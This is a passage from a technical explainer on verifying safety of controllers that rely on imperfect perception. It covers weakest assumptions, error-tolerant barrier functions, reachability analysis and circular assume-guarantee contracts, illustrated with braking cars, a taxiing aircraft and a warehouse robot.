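For the brake, the answer follows from the proof. An error does harm only if the controller fails to brake when the real gap d is already shorter than D(v), the gap below which a car with real speed v has to brake at once. At every decision, the estimator therefore has to ensure that

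d ≥ D(v), or the estimates make the controller brake

The two original bounds ensure this, but many others do too. At an estimated 20 metres per second, the controller brakes when the estimated gap is below 30.34 metres. D(20) is 27.51 metres, so an estimator that measures speed exactly may overstate the gap by up to 2.83 metres. One that measures the gap exactly may understate the speed by about 1.05 metres per second.

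### The weakest assumption

In computer science, the most permissive condition on the estimator that still guarantees the system is safe is called the weakest assumption. An estimator satisfies it if and only if the system with that estimator is safe. A fixed error bound usually guarantees safety but rejects some estimators that would also have been safe. The quotient applies the idea of a weakest assumption to contracts.

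A weakest assumption can depend on what has happened before. The toy car starts nine metres from a wall and moves two metres closer whenever the estimated gap is above 2 metres. After four moves it is one metre from the wall, and a fifth would crash it. The weakest assumption is therefore that the estimated gap exceeds 2 metres at most four times during the trip. If the car could start at either 9 or 5 metres, the limit falls to two, because the assumption has to keep the car safe from both starting points.

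This version uses only estimates, so a program on the car can check it by counting. A version that also uses the true gap amounts to the toy car's perception contract.

### Computing it automatically

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, compute weakest assumptions for systems that use a neural network for perception. The 2018 traffic-light proposal left open how a network's contract relates to the safety of the whole system, and this method connects the two. The method represents each part of the system as a labelled transition system, a finite set of states with named steps between them.

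1. Model the controller and the plant, leave out the camera and the network, and let the estimate take any value at every step. A preliminary check with perfect estimates finds faults that have nothing to do with perception.
2. Add an error state for violations of the safety property. Hide all steps except those the estimator shares with the rest of the system, which are the true states and the estimates, or the estimates alone.
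3. Mark as an error every state from which the model can reach the error state before the next estimate, because the estimator can no longer prevent the violation.
4. Merge states that the visible steps can't distinguish. If one of the merged states is an error, the whole group counts as an error. This is what lowers the toy car's limit from four to two when its starting point is uncertain.
5. Put no restriction on sequences that the model never produces. Then delete the error state and every step into it.

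The resulting contract accepts exactly the safe sequences. Computing it requires no images, unlike learning a contract from data, and the result holds for any network.

### An aircraft on a taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to TaxiNet, a 24-layer network that estimates an aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line from an image of the taxiway. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

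The coarsest model divides the position into left, centre and right, with the centre reaching 2.7 metres on either side of the line. It divides the heading into left, straight and right, with "straight" covering about 11.7 degrees on either side. The controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. A turn from a straight heading moves the aircraft one interval sideways and leaves it pointing that way, and a turn in the opposite direction straightens it. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight.

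An aircraft on the right side of the taxiway that also points right has to turn left, because any other action takes it off the taxiway or turns it too far. Three of the nine possible estimates produce a left turn, so any of the three is acceptable, even though two are wrong. Păsăreanu and colleagues call such a rule for a single true state a local specification. It has the same form as a perception contract, and their industrial partner uses these rules to work out requirements for the network.

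They also measured how often one version of the network misreads each position and heading, using 11,108 images. Multiplying the rates for position and heading, as their own probabilistic model does, gives the following:

| True position and heading | Safe commands | Estimate exactly right | Estimate breaks the assumption |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Centre, straight | any | 65% | 0% |
| Centre, pointing left | right, straight | 92% | 0.2% |
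| Left, straight | right, straight | 22% | 1.4% |
| Left, pointing left | right | 31% | 2.9% |
| Centre, pointing right | left, straight | 50% | 10% |
| Right, straight | left, straight | 41% | 12% |
| Right, pointing right | left | 31% | 26% |

The network's accuracy is a poor guide to danger here. The network is least accurate when the aircraft is on the left and pointing straight, but almost all of those errors are harmless. It is more accurate when the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, yet a quarter of its estimates there break the assumption.

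The assumption can also serve as a monitor that stops the aircraft at the first estimate it forbids. Model checking with PRISM confirmed that the monitored model never violates either safety property. However, the monitor would stop the aircraft often, after about 15 estimates on average, given the rates above and treating successive images as independent. Păsăreanu and colleagues tested two versions of the network and found that with both, the chance of a violation approaches certainty on long runs, though more slowly with the more accurate version.

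### What the grid leaves out

The assumption for estimates alone has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft. With 101 position intervals instead of three, the assumption has 301 states and the rest of the model has 92,709. The computation then takes 82 seconds on a laptop. Păsăreanu and colleagues conclude that such assumptions are small enough for monitors.

In every case, the monitor has as many states as there are combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can safely occupy. It is this small because it tracks the aircraft by dead reckoning. The model's starting state is known and each command has exactly one result, so the past estimates determine the past commands and therefore the true state.

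This makes the assumption too easy to satisfy. An estimator can pass without a camera by always reporting "centre, straight", because the modelled aircraft starts there and never drifts. A real aircraft pointing 10 degrees off the line also counts as straight, but it would leave the taxiway after about 46 metres if it held that heading.

The local specifications catch this estimator if engineers test it in every true state, because it fails whenever the aircraft is on the right and pointing right. Adding drift to the model would also catch it, but past estimates would then no longer determine the true state. With enough drift, no sequence of estimates would be safe for every place the aircraft might be, so the method would return an empty assumption.

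Even with a finer grid, the larger models still have only three headings, and a turn still moves the aircraft by one interval. That interval is more than 5 metres on the coarse grid and 16 centimetres on the finest, so the two grids describe aircraft that handle very differently. Deriving a requirement for a real aircraft would take a model with a time step, a speed and every movement the aircraft could make in that time.

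### Margins in differential dynamic logic

A finite model classifies estimates as acceptable or unacceptable. With continuous distances and speeds, engineers can also measure how close the machine comes to a violation. *Measuring Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Xiang, Lanotte and colleagues, 2024) defines two such margins in differential dynamic logic, the logic used in the KeYmaera X proofs. The paper considers attackers who shift a sensor's reading by up to a set amount, but the same mathematics applies to accidental errors within that limit.

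- Forward safety is the shortest distance between a state the system can reach and an unsafe state.
- Backward safety is the shortest distance between a permitted starting state and a starting state from which the system could become unsafe.

If either margin is positive, the system is safe, and if either is negative, the system can violate the property. For example, a cooler must keep a room at or below 105 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree a minute, and the controller checks it at least once a minute and switches the cooling on above 100. Starting from 100, the room never gets hotter than 101, so forward safety is 4 degrees. Backward safety is 5 degrees, because the room could have started at 105 and still been safe. If the thermometer can be wrong by 0.3 degrees, the room may reach 101.3, so forward safety falls to 3.7 while backward safety stays at 5.

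Xiang and colleagues prove that a larger error bound never increases either margin. An engineer can therefore raise the bound until a margin reaches zero, and the controller tolerates any error below that bound. When a margin is exactly zero, the system may be barely safe or barely unsafe.

Their car uses the same braking rule as D(v), with exact readings. Both margins are zero because the rule lets the car stop arbitrarily close to the obstacle, so the proof allows no sensor error. Their safer controller adds 2 metres per second to the measured speed before applying the rule, and the car starts correspondingly farther from the obstacle. With exact readings, it always stays more than 2 metres away. If the measured speed can be wrong by 1 metre per second, it stays more than half a metre away. The same algebra gives a margin of (2 − e)²/2 metres for a speed error of up to e, which falls to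 zero when e is 2 metres per second.

It is often hard to find every state that a system with faulty sensors can reach, so Xiang and colleagues also bound how far those states can be from the ones the system reaches with exact readings. For the car, KeYmaera X verified a bound of 1.5 metres, and subtracting it from the original 2 metres leaves the half metre.

Backward safety is harder to interpret for a car because a starting state has both a gap and a speed. In one example, the nearest dangerous start is one metre closer and one metre per second faster, and the calculation combines these into a distance of √2. Measuring speed in kilometres per hour would change both that distance and the percentage of the margin that a sensor error removes. Forward safety avoids the problem here because it involves only the gap.

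Once an engineer knows the tolerance, it can become the sensor's contract. For the safer controller, the contract would require the measured speed to be within 2 metres per second of the real speed. Xiang has since published *Sensor Tolerance Contracts* (NASA Formal Methods, 2026). *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) avoids numerical margins by restricting the logic so that every property it can express survives sufficiently small disturbances. This keeps error terms out of the proofs, but anyone choosing a sensor still needs to know how small the disturbances must be.

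### How old the data may be

A tolerance can also be a length of time. At a real gap of 40 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, our car could accelerate as hard as possible for 0.58 seconds before it had to brake. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (Malik, 2026) converts safety conditions on position into time budgets like this one before the machine runs, so the software doesn't have to predict the motion during the drive. On a braking benchmark, the check needed about one-sixtieth of the computation used by a method that does predict the motion.

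*Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) derives limits on the age and error of perception data for a simulated warehouse robot. The robot drives 12 metres to a dock at up to 0.5 metres per second while a worker walks across its path. It must stay at least 0.40 metres from the worker and stop within 0.10 metres of the dock. For a hand-written controller, the quotient requires perception to deliver data at most 0.40 seconds old and to overstate the distance to the worker by at most 0.30 metres.

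The controller's safety margin shows what these limits are worth. With the oldest permitted data and 0.05 seconds until the next decision, a robot at full speed needs a reported distance of at least 1.64 metres:

```
required clearance                              0.40 m
error in the reported distance                  0.30 m
worker approaching at 1.5 m/s for 0.45 s        0.675 m
robot moving at 0.5 m/s for 0.45 s              0.225 m
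small allowances for both movements             0.04 m
```

Movement during those 0.45 seconds takes up three times as much room as the error in the reported distance, so this robot could benefit more from fresher data than from a more accurate detector.

Damera and colleagues first declared the two limits as guarantees of an existing perception component and designed the controller to rely on them. When they later treated perception as the missing part, the quotient returned the same limits, because a missing part has to satisfy the assumptions of the existing ones. The quotient depends on the controller's contract rather than its code, so it can't show whether the code would tolerate more error.

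The derived requirement was still useful. Perception code written only for the mission delivered data that was too old when the system was overloaded, and the robot never docked. A language model then wrote new code to meet the derived requirement. The first run of that code exposed a lost lidar scan, a case the tests had not covered. After Damera and colleagues added that case, the robot met its requirements in 30 of 30 simulated runs. This shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent.

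### The robot that docked beside its dock

The robot's localisation software estimates its position to within 0.05 metres when the robot is at rest, provided the robot has not turned faster than 1.0 radian per second (about 57 degrees per second) in the two seconds before stopping. The controller decides how fast the robot turns, so the quotient for a missing controller includes this limit, which a requirement describing only the mission omits.

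Damera and colleagues tested a controller that spins at 1.2 radians per second and then stops just before the dock. It passed every test of the mission-only requirement, because those tests simulated perfect localisation, but failed every test of the derived requirement. In all nine runs of the full simulation, the estimated position was inside the dock and the system reported success, but the robot was 0.26 metres away. In the same nine scenarios, a controller that respected the turning limit docked correctly every time.

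Localisation had met its contract, which guarantees nothing after a fast turn. The error bound was correct and tight enough for docking, but the controller had broken the condition the bound depended on, much as Alice's braking did by tilting its lidars. Damera and colleagues built this controller to show the effect, so nine failures out of nine are little evidence of how often it would happen by accident. The mistake is easy to make, though. The first version of their own hand-written controller turned at 1.9 radians per second, and only checking it against the derived requirement exposed the problem.

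### Requirements that nothing can meet

A derived requirement may be impossible to satisfy with the available components. Damera and colleagues tried 288 simple controllers while changing what the perception and localisation components guarantee. The quotient refers to the true distance to the worker, which no controller can read. They therefore also wrote a stricter version that uses only what the controller receives.

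| Change | Safe controllers | Pass the quotient | Pass the stricter version | Pass the mission-only requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Data up to 0.80 s old | 12 | 12 | 0 | 120 |
| Data up to 0.20 s old | 24 | 24 | 12 | 120 |
| Position at rest accurate to 0.20 m | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 |

With data up to 0.80 seconds old, 12 controllers are still safe, but the stricter version rejects them all because it allows for the worst value of every error at once. A better analysis might accept some of them. Nothing can help in the last case, where the robot must stop within 0.10 metres of the dock but its position estimate is accurate only to within 0.20 metres. The mission-only requirement accepts the same 120 controllers in every case, including 96 that are unsafe even before any change.

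The same can happen to an estimator. If no available sensor satisfies the weakest assumption, engineers can't loosen it, because it already admits every estimator that keeps the modelled system safe. They can check whether the model is too crude. In the coarse taxiway grid, an aircraft 2.8 metres right of the line is in the outermost interval, so the model counts a right turn as leaving the taxiway even though more than 5 metres remain. If the model isn't too crude, they have to change the controller, the machine or the safety property. Xiang's car needed only a different controller. Its original rule tolerated no error, but with 2 metres per second added to the measured speed, the rule could work with an ordinary speed sensor.

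## Controllers that are safe for every state the estimate allows

The controllers for the taxiing aircraft and the warehouse robot were already finished, and the question was how accurate the estimator had to be. Often, though, engineers can't improve the estimator and have to design the controller around its errors. An estimate and its error bound define a set of possible true states, and the controller has to choose one action that is safe in all of them.

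The braking rule could be safe for every state the estimate allowed because the shortest possible gap and the highest possible speed were always the worst case. Most machines have no single worst state, as in the example of the tyre in the road, so they need a more general method. Control barrier functions test an inequality at the current moment, while reachability analysis computes in advance every way the motion could become unsafe.

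### The ordinary barrier inequality

A control barrier function h is a function of the state that is zero or more wherever the machine is safe. The controller keeps it from falling below zero by ensuring that

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from danger, h may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all.

Most of these methods assume that the motion has the form f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the action. The inequality then becomes

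L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)·u + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

Here L_f h is the rate at which h changes without any action, and L_g h is how much each unit of action adds to that rate.

For the emergency brake, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/16, with u as the deceleration. If α(h) = h, the inequality is −v + (v/8)u + h ≥ 0. At a gap of 35 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, h is 10 and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. The required deceleration rises to the full 8 m/s² as h falls to zero, so the car brakes progressively, unlike the earlier rule, which had only full braking or none. A safety filter built this way picks whichever action satisfying the inequality is closest to the everyday controller's choice.

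### Adding the error bound

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, evaluate the same expression at the estimate and require a margin:

L_f h(x̂) + L_g h(x̂)·u + α(h(x̂)) ≥ ε(M_f + M_α + M_g‖u‖)

The estimation error has size at most ε. The three M's are the Lipschitz constants of L_f h, α(h) and L_g h, respectively. Each constant limits how much its function can change per unit change in the state.

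Moving from the estimate to the true state changes the left-hand side by at most the right-hand side, so the ordinary inequality still holds at the true state. The last term grows with the action because an error in the action's predicted effect matters more when the action is stronger.

For the car, errors of up to 1.5 metres and 0.5 metres per second have a combined size of at most 1.58. Suppose the estimates are 35 metres and 20 metres per second.

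| Rule | Required deceleration |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary inequality at the estimate | 4.0 m/s² |
| Ordinary inequality at the worst possible state | 5.2 m/s² |
| Measurement-robust inequality | 6.9 m/s² |

The third rule is stricter than necessary because it merges the two error limits into one and allows for the worst change in every term at once. Its advantage is that it doesn't require searching for the worst state.

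Dean and colleagues also turn the inequality round to find how much error it tolerates. In every safe state, the error must be smaller than the larger of these two numbers:

```
size of L_g h / (2 M_g)
(L_f h + α(h)) / (2 (M_f + M_α))
```

The first number is large when the action has a strong and predictable effect, and the second is large when the machine is safe without any action. For the car at 20 metres per second, the first number is 10, which would allow a gap error of almost 10 metres. This error is implausibly large because the theory puts no limit on the action, and a car with unlimited braking could correct almost any mistake at the last moment.

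Real brakes can slow the car by at most 8 m/s². At an estimated speed of 20 m/s, the measurement-robust inequality requires harder braking than that once the estimated gap falls below 32.5 metres, although the car can still stop in time from an estimated 27.8 metres in every state the estimate allows. Between those two distances, full braking would keep the car safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees this. The usual remedy is to let the software relax the inequality with a penalty, which also gives up the guarantee.

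The theory was tested on a simulated Segway that must not tilt too far. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured tilt, the Segway left the safe set under an ordinary filter but stayed inside it under the robust filter. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the tilt and position. This supports the method, but the runs did not quite meet the theorem's conditions. The largest error in the run with the robust filter was 0.201, just over the assumed bound of 0.2, and the Lipschitz constants came from a grid of sample points, which can miss the steepest slope. The theory also assumes that each measurement determines the true state uniquely, so it doesn't cover a case such as a lorry hidden in fog.

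*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) describes a filter that can be built without knowing the error bound. Its margin depends only on L_g h, for example γ₁y + γ₂y², where y is the size of L_g h and the designer chooses the two constants. For the car, this adds γ₁ + γ₂v/8 to the required deceleration. If estimation errors change the braking command by no more than γ₁, the machine is still sure to stay in the original safe set. If they change it by more, the machine is only sure to stay in a larger set, enlarged by an amount the theory gives.

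Nanayakkara and colleagues point out that such a filter exists whenever an ordinary barrier function does, which isn't true of the measurement-robust version. But this existence result again requires unlimited actions. Staying in the enlarged set also doesn't keep the car safe unless h includes a buffer, because h = −2 means the car needs two metres more than it has.

### Keeping a fallback within the limits of the brakes

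*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) deals with limited actions directly. It starts from a backup controller that respects the limits and a small backup set in which that controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, the backup controller is full braking and the backup set is standing still. A state counts as safe if the backup controller can take the machine from there to the backup set without violating the safety property.

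With an exact state, software can check this by simulating the next few seconds. With an estimate, the simulation starts in the wrong place, and the controller also reacts to the estimate instead of the true state. The method therefore puts a tube around the simulated path, wide enough to contain the true one. An estimate x̂ belongs to the shrunken set if, for a simulation lasting T seconds:

```
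h(simulated state after τ seconds) ≥ margin(τ)    for every τ from 0 to T
h_b(simulated state after T seconds) ≥ final margin
```

The function h_b is non-negative exactly in the backup set. Each margin is at least the largest drop in h, or in h_b at the end, from the centre of the tube to any point inside it.

If the estimate is in this set, the true state is safe. The true path stays in the tube, so h on the true path is at least the simulated value minus the margin, and that difference is zero or more. By the same argument, the true path ends in the backup set. The backup controller can therefore bring the true state to safety.

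How conservative the controller must be depends on how fast the tube widens. At an estimated 20 metres per second, the car takes 2.5 seconds to stop under full braking. A speed error of 0.5 metres per second adds 1.25 metres to the gap error in that time, so the gap error grows from 1.5 metres to 2.75. This is almost exactly the 2.77 metres that the same errors add to the gap the car needs to stop. The method's general formula allows the error to grow exponentially, so it gives a far looser bound of about 19 metres for the same car. A second formula, for linear systems, gives 4.5 metres.

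While the estimate is in the shrunken set, a filter searches for permitted actions that will keep it there and picks the one closest to the everyday controller's choice. If there is no such action, the backup controller takes over. The backup controller never commands more than the brakes can deliver, so a safe action always exists. In the basic version, the proof has the backup controller follow the simulation, without using new measurements, until the system reaches the backup set. A second version widens the tube to include the corrections that new measurements may cause, so the backup controller can keep using those measurements.

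van Wijk and colleagues demonstrate the method on a point moving along a line and on a rotating spacecraft that must turn no faster than 0.1 radians per second. On the spacecraft, the standard backup method, which trusts the estimate, broke the speed limit, and the new one stayed within it and within the limits on torque. The examples are illustrations more than proofs. The spacecraft's error bound was an assumption, and the simulation of the moving point left out some terms of the inequality for simplicity. The theory itself leaves out disturbances such as wind, and it requires the backup controller to tolerate the estimation error inside the backup set.

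### The value function in reachability analysis

Barrier methods need someone to supply h or a backup controller. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe states from the equations of motion. Let l(x) be the distance from state x to the nearest failure, such as a collision, with negative values inside the failure set. The value function gives the closest approach to failure when the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

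V(x) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of the smallest l reached before time T

If V(x) is above zero, the controller can avoid failure until time T whatever the disturbance does. Otherwise, the disturbance can force a failure. The standard way to compute V is to cover the state space with a grid and work backwards from time T. The result is as tight as the model and grid allow, but each additional state variable multiplies the number of grid points.

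### RoVer-CoRe: checking a fixed controller

RoVer-CoRe, a method by Lin and colleagues, combines the sensor, estimator, controller and plant into one loop and treats the estimation error as another disturbance. Because the controller is fixed, the formula for V no longer includes a maximum over control inputs, and the computation finds the worst errors for that controller.

If the controller is simple, the method can find those errors exactly. For a neural network, it uses a verification tool to bound the actions the network might output at each true state, then assumes the worst action within those bounds. The method may therefore reject a safe controller, but it can't approve an unsafe one.

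The first case study is an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second, which must stay within 10 metres of the centre line. A neural network estimates its position and heading from camera images, and a simple formula sets the steering. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors in a flight simulator and computed V for increasingly large error bounds. Each computation used about a million grid points and took at most two seconds. An aircraft that started on the centre line, pointing straight, was safe for 20 seconds with bounds that covered up to 99.68 per cent of the measured errors. The proof does not cover the remaining errors, roughly one in 300.

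The controller failed at 99.7 per cent, but others with the same formula and different constants passed. The computation also showed that a controller that reacts too strongly to its estimated position overcorrects and leaves the runway. One that reacts too strongly to its estimated heading can drift off while appearing aligned.

The second case study is a lunar rover that saves energy by driving with its headlights off. In the dark, its position error may grow by 0.1 metres per second in each direction and its heading error by 0.02 radians per second. Bounding the actions of its controllers took about 30 minutes, and computing V took another 20 seconds. Lin and colleagues also simulated 10,000 runs from every grid point with random errors. The simulations missed many states that the worst-case analysis found unsafe, because random errors rarely combine in the most harmful way.

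They then computed how long the rover could drive in the dark before its errors might take it somewhere it couldn't stay safe even with perfect knowledge. The resulting rule switches on the lights just before that limit. In the simulated runs that had previously ended in collisions, the rover stayed safe and still drove in the dark for long periods.

An existing tool, NNV 2.0, tracks sets of states forward in time using simple shapes such as boxes. Each shape is slightly too large, and the excess accumulates. On a simplified rover problem, the unsafe region it computed was 1.9 times the size of RoVer-CoRe's for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times for 2.5 seconds.

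### Making the uncertainty part of the state

RoVer-CoRe can check a controller but doesn't work out the best action for an uncertain estimate. Paudel and Borquez work out that action by redefining the state. Their state contains the quantities the machine knows exactly, the estimates of the others, and the covariance, a table that describes how uncertain those estimates are and how their errors are related. The controller has access to all of these, so it can choose a different action for each combination.

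The equations of motion now include the filter, so they also describe how the covariance grows as the machine moves and shrinks as measurements arrive. Each new measurement also shifts the estimate by an amount that depends on how far the measurement is from the filter's prediction. This difference is unpredictable, so the method assumes the worst value within a limit, usually three standard deviations. The method also enlarges the failure set by three standard deviations of the estimated position.

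If V is positive, the errors follow a bell curve and the filter's uncertainty estimate is correct, then the true position is outside the failure set with a probability of at least 98.9 per cent in two dimensions. This guarantee applies to each instant separately, not to a whole run. Over 100 independent instants, each with exactly that probability, the chance of being safe at all of them would be 33 per cent. Errors at neighbouring instants are not independent, so the real figure would differ, but it can't be obtained from the theorem.

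Paudel and Borquez simulated a vehicle fleeing a pursuer, a small drone passing an obstacle in the wind, and a car driving past an obstacle and away from the beacon it uses to find its position. They compared their filter with ordinary reachability, with and without fixed padding. The padding was three standard deviations of either the typical uncertainty or the largest uncertainty the analysis covered. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a collision, with a range for the pursuit because it used three levels of initial uncertainty.

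| Filter | Pursuit | Drone | Car |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, trusting the estimate | 24.3–30.4 | 70.8 | 61.3 |
| Typical padding | 7.1–10.7 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Largest padding | 4.1–7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Estimation-aware | 0.1–2.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the drone and the car, the new filter was as safe as the largest padding and less cautious. The car passed the obstacle with an average clearance of 0.70 metres, compared with 1.14 under the largest padding, and the filter acted in 29 per cent of time steps rather than 49. The advantage over typical padding is smaller. Typical padding let both machines pass even closer, but with four collisions in 2,000 drone runs and three in 2,000 car runs.

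The new filter improved safety most in the pursuit, but it was also most cautious there, intervening in 91 to 100 per cent of runs. All runs started just outside the region that the filter's own analysis classified as unsafe, which may have favoured it. The worst collision rate, 2.5 per cent of runs, can exceed the theorem's 1.1 per cent limit on risk because that limit applies to a single instant, and each five-second run contains many.

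The value functions V in these experiments were also approximations, learned by neural networks because six or nine quantities are too many for a grid. In the part of the pursuit problem that a grid could handle, the network marked between 4 and 8.5 per cent of the unsafe region as safe. The simulations are good evidence that the idea works, but a proof would also need a bound on the network's error.

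### One joint analysis or separate contracts

A cautious controller has the most trouble when it can pass an obstacle on either side. Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, divide existing filters into those that test the estimate with a margin and those that test every possible state. In their simulations, filters that used a margin tended to allow collisions as the errors grew, while those that tested every state became indecisive when the obstacle might be on either side.

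Rober and colleagues' compromise assumes the worst state for the part of the inequality that doesn't depend on the action, but evaluates the action's effect only at the estimated state. The machine therefore commits to the side the estimate suggests. The guarantee holds only if the chosen action satisfies the inequality in every possible state, which a quick calculation checks afterwards. They also trained a less cautious version without the guarantee. It steered a four-legged robot through obstacles despite position errors that had caused the robot to hit one when it used an ordinary filter.

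The number of state variables limits reachability more than it limits barrier functions. A barrier filter evaluates its inequality only at the current estimate, and Rober and colleagues could use theirs on a drone with 12 state variables. Reachability computed on a grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three variables and 10¹⁸ for nine. Including the covariance makes this worse, because it adds n(n + 1)/2 variables for n estimated quantities. The car's three estimates become nine variables, and ten estimates would become 65.

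The methods also differ in how much they need to know about the estimator, which determines what happens when a supplier replaces it.

| Method | What it uses about the estimator | After a replacement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement-robust barrier | Error bound | Nothing to redo if the bound still holds |
| Output-feedback backup | Error bound over time and size of corrections | Recompute the margins if either grows |
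| RoVer-CoRe, as tested | Error bound | Nothing to redo if the bound still holds |
| Estimation-aware reachability | Filter equations and noise levels | Learn the value function again |

In both RoVer-CoRe case studies, Lin and colleagues replaced the sensor and estimator with the true state plus a bounded error. The result therefore still holds for a retrained camera network whose error stays within the bound, as it would under a contract. If the loop contained the full sensor and estimator, as the method allows in principle, any change to them would require a new analysis. Even with the bounded error, a new controller requires a new analysis, which takes seconds for the aircraft and about half an hour for the rover.

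The estimation-aware method can be less cautious because it includes the estimator. Its analysis of the car accounts for uncertainty that is low near the beacon and grows as the car drives away, whereas a contract with one fixed bound has to allow for the largest uncertainty everywhere. However, a new filter or a noisier sensor changes the equations, and learning the value function for the pursuit problem took 1.8 hours. That is manageable for one vehicle, but the method doesn't give a supplier a specification to meet.

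Engineers can get some of both by using a joint analysis to write the contract. Any team can test a network against the largest error bound with which the taxiing aircraft remained safe, without knowing how the controller works. This bound came from analysing the controller and the aircraft together, so it can be looser than one derived from general margins. However, it is a single bound for the whole runway, and a contract for the car with the beacon would need a bound that depends on where the car drives.

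## When estimator and controller depend on each other

An error bound that depends on how the car drives makes the proof circular. Suppose a camera measures the gap to within 1.5 metres as long as the car drives gently, because hard braking tilts the camera, as it did Alice's lidars. The controller drives gently as long as the estimates are accurate, because a large error can make it brake hard unnecessarily. We want to prove both that the estimates are accurate and that the car drives gently, but the proof of each assumes the other.

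### Two kept contracts and a false conclusion

The problem appears even with two components that each output one number. The first copies b into a, which guarantees that a is 0 if b is 0. The second copies a into b, which guarantees that b is 0 if a is 0. If we connect them with no delay, the only remaining requirement is a = b, which a = b = 7 satisfies. With these values, both components still satisfy their contracts because neither one's assumption holds.

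In the same way, a trip with large errors and hard braking throughout violates neither the camera's contract nor the controller's. *A contract negotiation scheme for safety verification of interconnected systems* (2023) warns that the joint conclusion may seem intuitive but doesn't follow directly. The composition formula avoids this mistake by adding an assumption that excludes large errors combined with hard braking. But both quantities are internal to the car, so no condition on the weather or the road can ensure this assumption holds.

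Now let a start at 0 and copy the previous value of b instead of the current one. Then b is 0 at the start, so a is 0 at the next step, so b is 0 again, and neither can ever be 7.

### Induction over time

The general result needs three conditions. Let E(k) mean that the estimator's guarantee holds at step k, and let M(k) mean that the guarantee about the car's motion holds at step k.

1. E(0) and M(0) hold.
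2. If M holds at every step up to k, then E(k+1) holds.
3. If E holds at every step up to k, then M(k+1) holds.

Then E and M hold at every step. To prove this, suppose one of them fails, and let n be the first step at which either does. By condition 1, n is not 0. Both guarantees hold at every step before n, so by conditions 2 and 3 they also hold at n, which is a contradiction.

The circular argument needs only one delay. Condition 3 may also use E(k+1), because condition 2 has already established it from earlier steps. This matters for a car, where the controller acts on the current estimate and the order of events is motion, image, estimate, command and new motion.

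*Safety by Invariance, Liveness through Refinement* (Takayama, Iovine and colleagues, 2026) uses this order to combine a slow planner with a fast controller. The planner reads the state at the start of each sampling period and holds its command until the next one. Neither layer therefore needs the other's output at the same instant, so the proof can proceed one period at a time.

The induction works for safety properties but not for liveness properties. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction, and each promises to go eventually if the other does. Both can wait forever without breaking their promises, and there is no first step at which anything fails.

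### A brake released too early

Suppose the estimator overstates the gap by at most 1.5 metres normally, but by up to 4 metres under hard braking. The controller still uses the threshold from the worked braking proof, 30.34 metres at an estimated 20 metres per second, which allows for a gap error of only 1.5 metres. The following sequence is possible, with decisions 0.1 seconds apart and the speed always underestimated by 0.5 metres per second:

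| Real speed | Real gap | Estimated gap | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21.1 m/s | 30.55 m | 32.05 m | 27.83 m | don't brake |
| 21.3 m/s | 28.43 m | 29.93 m | 28.36 m | brake |
| 20.5 m/s | 26.34 m | 30.34 m | 26.27 m | release |
| 20.7 m/s | 24.28 m | | 26.78 m | too late |

At the third decision, the car has moved two metres closer to the lorry, but the pitched camera makes the gap look longer than before. The controller releases the brakes at a real gap of 26.34 metres, although releasing them is safe only at 28.84 metres or more. If the driver then accelerates, the car hits the lorry at about 6.3 metres per second, even if it brakes fully starting at the fourth decision.

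Every effect in this sequence comes after its cause, but the proof fails at condition 2 because the error bound of 1.5 metres doesn't follow from what the car did just before.

One repair is to hold the brakes until the car stands still. The braking case of the proof uses no estimates, so it holds for any estimation error once full braking has begun. The controller then relies on the 1.5-metre bound only when the brakes are off and the camera is level. The car in the table would stop about seven centimetres from the lorry. However, a false alarm would also bring the car to a complete stop, possibly with traffic close behind.

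The other repair is to use the larger bound while the car is braking. At an estimated 20 metres per second, the controller still starts braking below 30.34 metres but doesn't release the brakes until the estimate reaches 28.84 + 4 = 32.84 metres, so the brakes stay on at the reading of 30.34 metres. The induction works again because the bound at each decision depends only on the car's earlier actions, which are available to the controller.

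Both repairs must account for the driver, whose braking can pitch the camera too. If the driver brakes hard and then lets go, a controller that sets the bound from its own commands alone will use the wrong one, so it should use the car's measured deceleration. If the camera takes half a second to level out after braking ends, the larger bound must apply for another five decisions.

Engineers could also avoid the circular dependency by always allowing for 4 metres. The estimator's guarantee would then not depend on the controller, but the car would brake 2.5 metres earlier on every approach.

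### Continuous time

Physical motion does not happen in discrete steps, so there may be no first moment at which a guarantee fails. *Assume-guarantee contracts for continuous-time systems* (Saoud, Girard and Fribourg, 2021) gives an example in which a component's output x starts at 0 and grows at a rate of √w, where w is its input. The component's contract is that if the input stays at 0, so does the output. If the output is fed back as the input, x grows at a rate of √x. The output can then stay at 0, but it can also follow x = t²/4, whose rate of change, t/2, equals √x. In the second case the component still never breaks its contract, because the output is 0 at time 0 and the input is already above 0 at every later moment.

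Saoud and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways of keeping a contract:

- Weak satisfaction: if the inputs meet the assumption up to time t, the output meets the guarantee up to time t.
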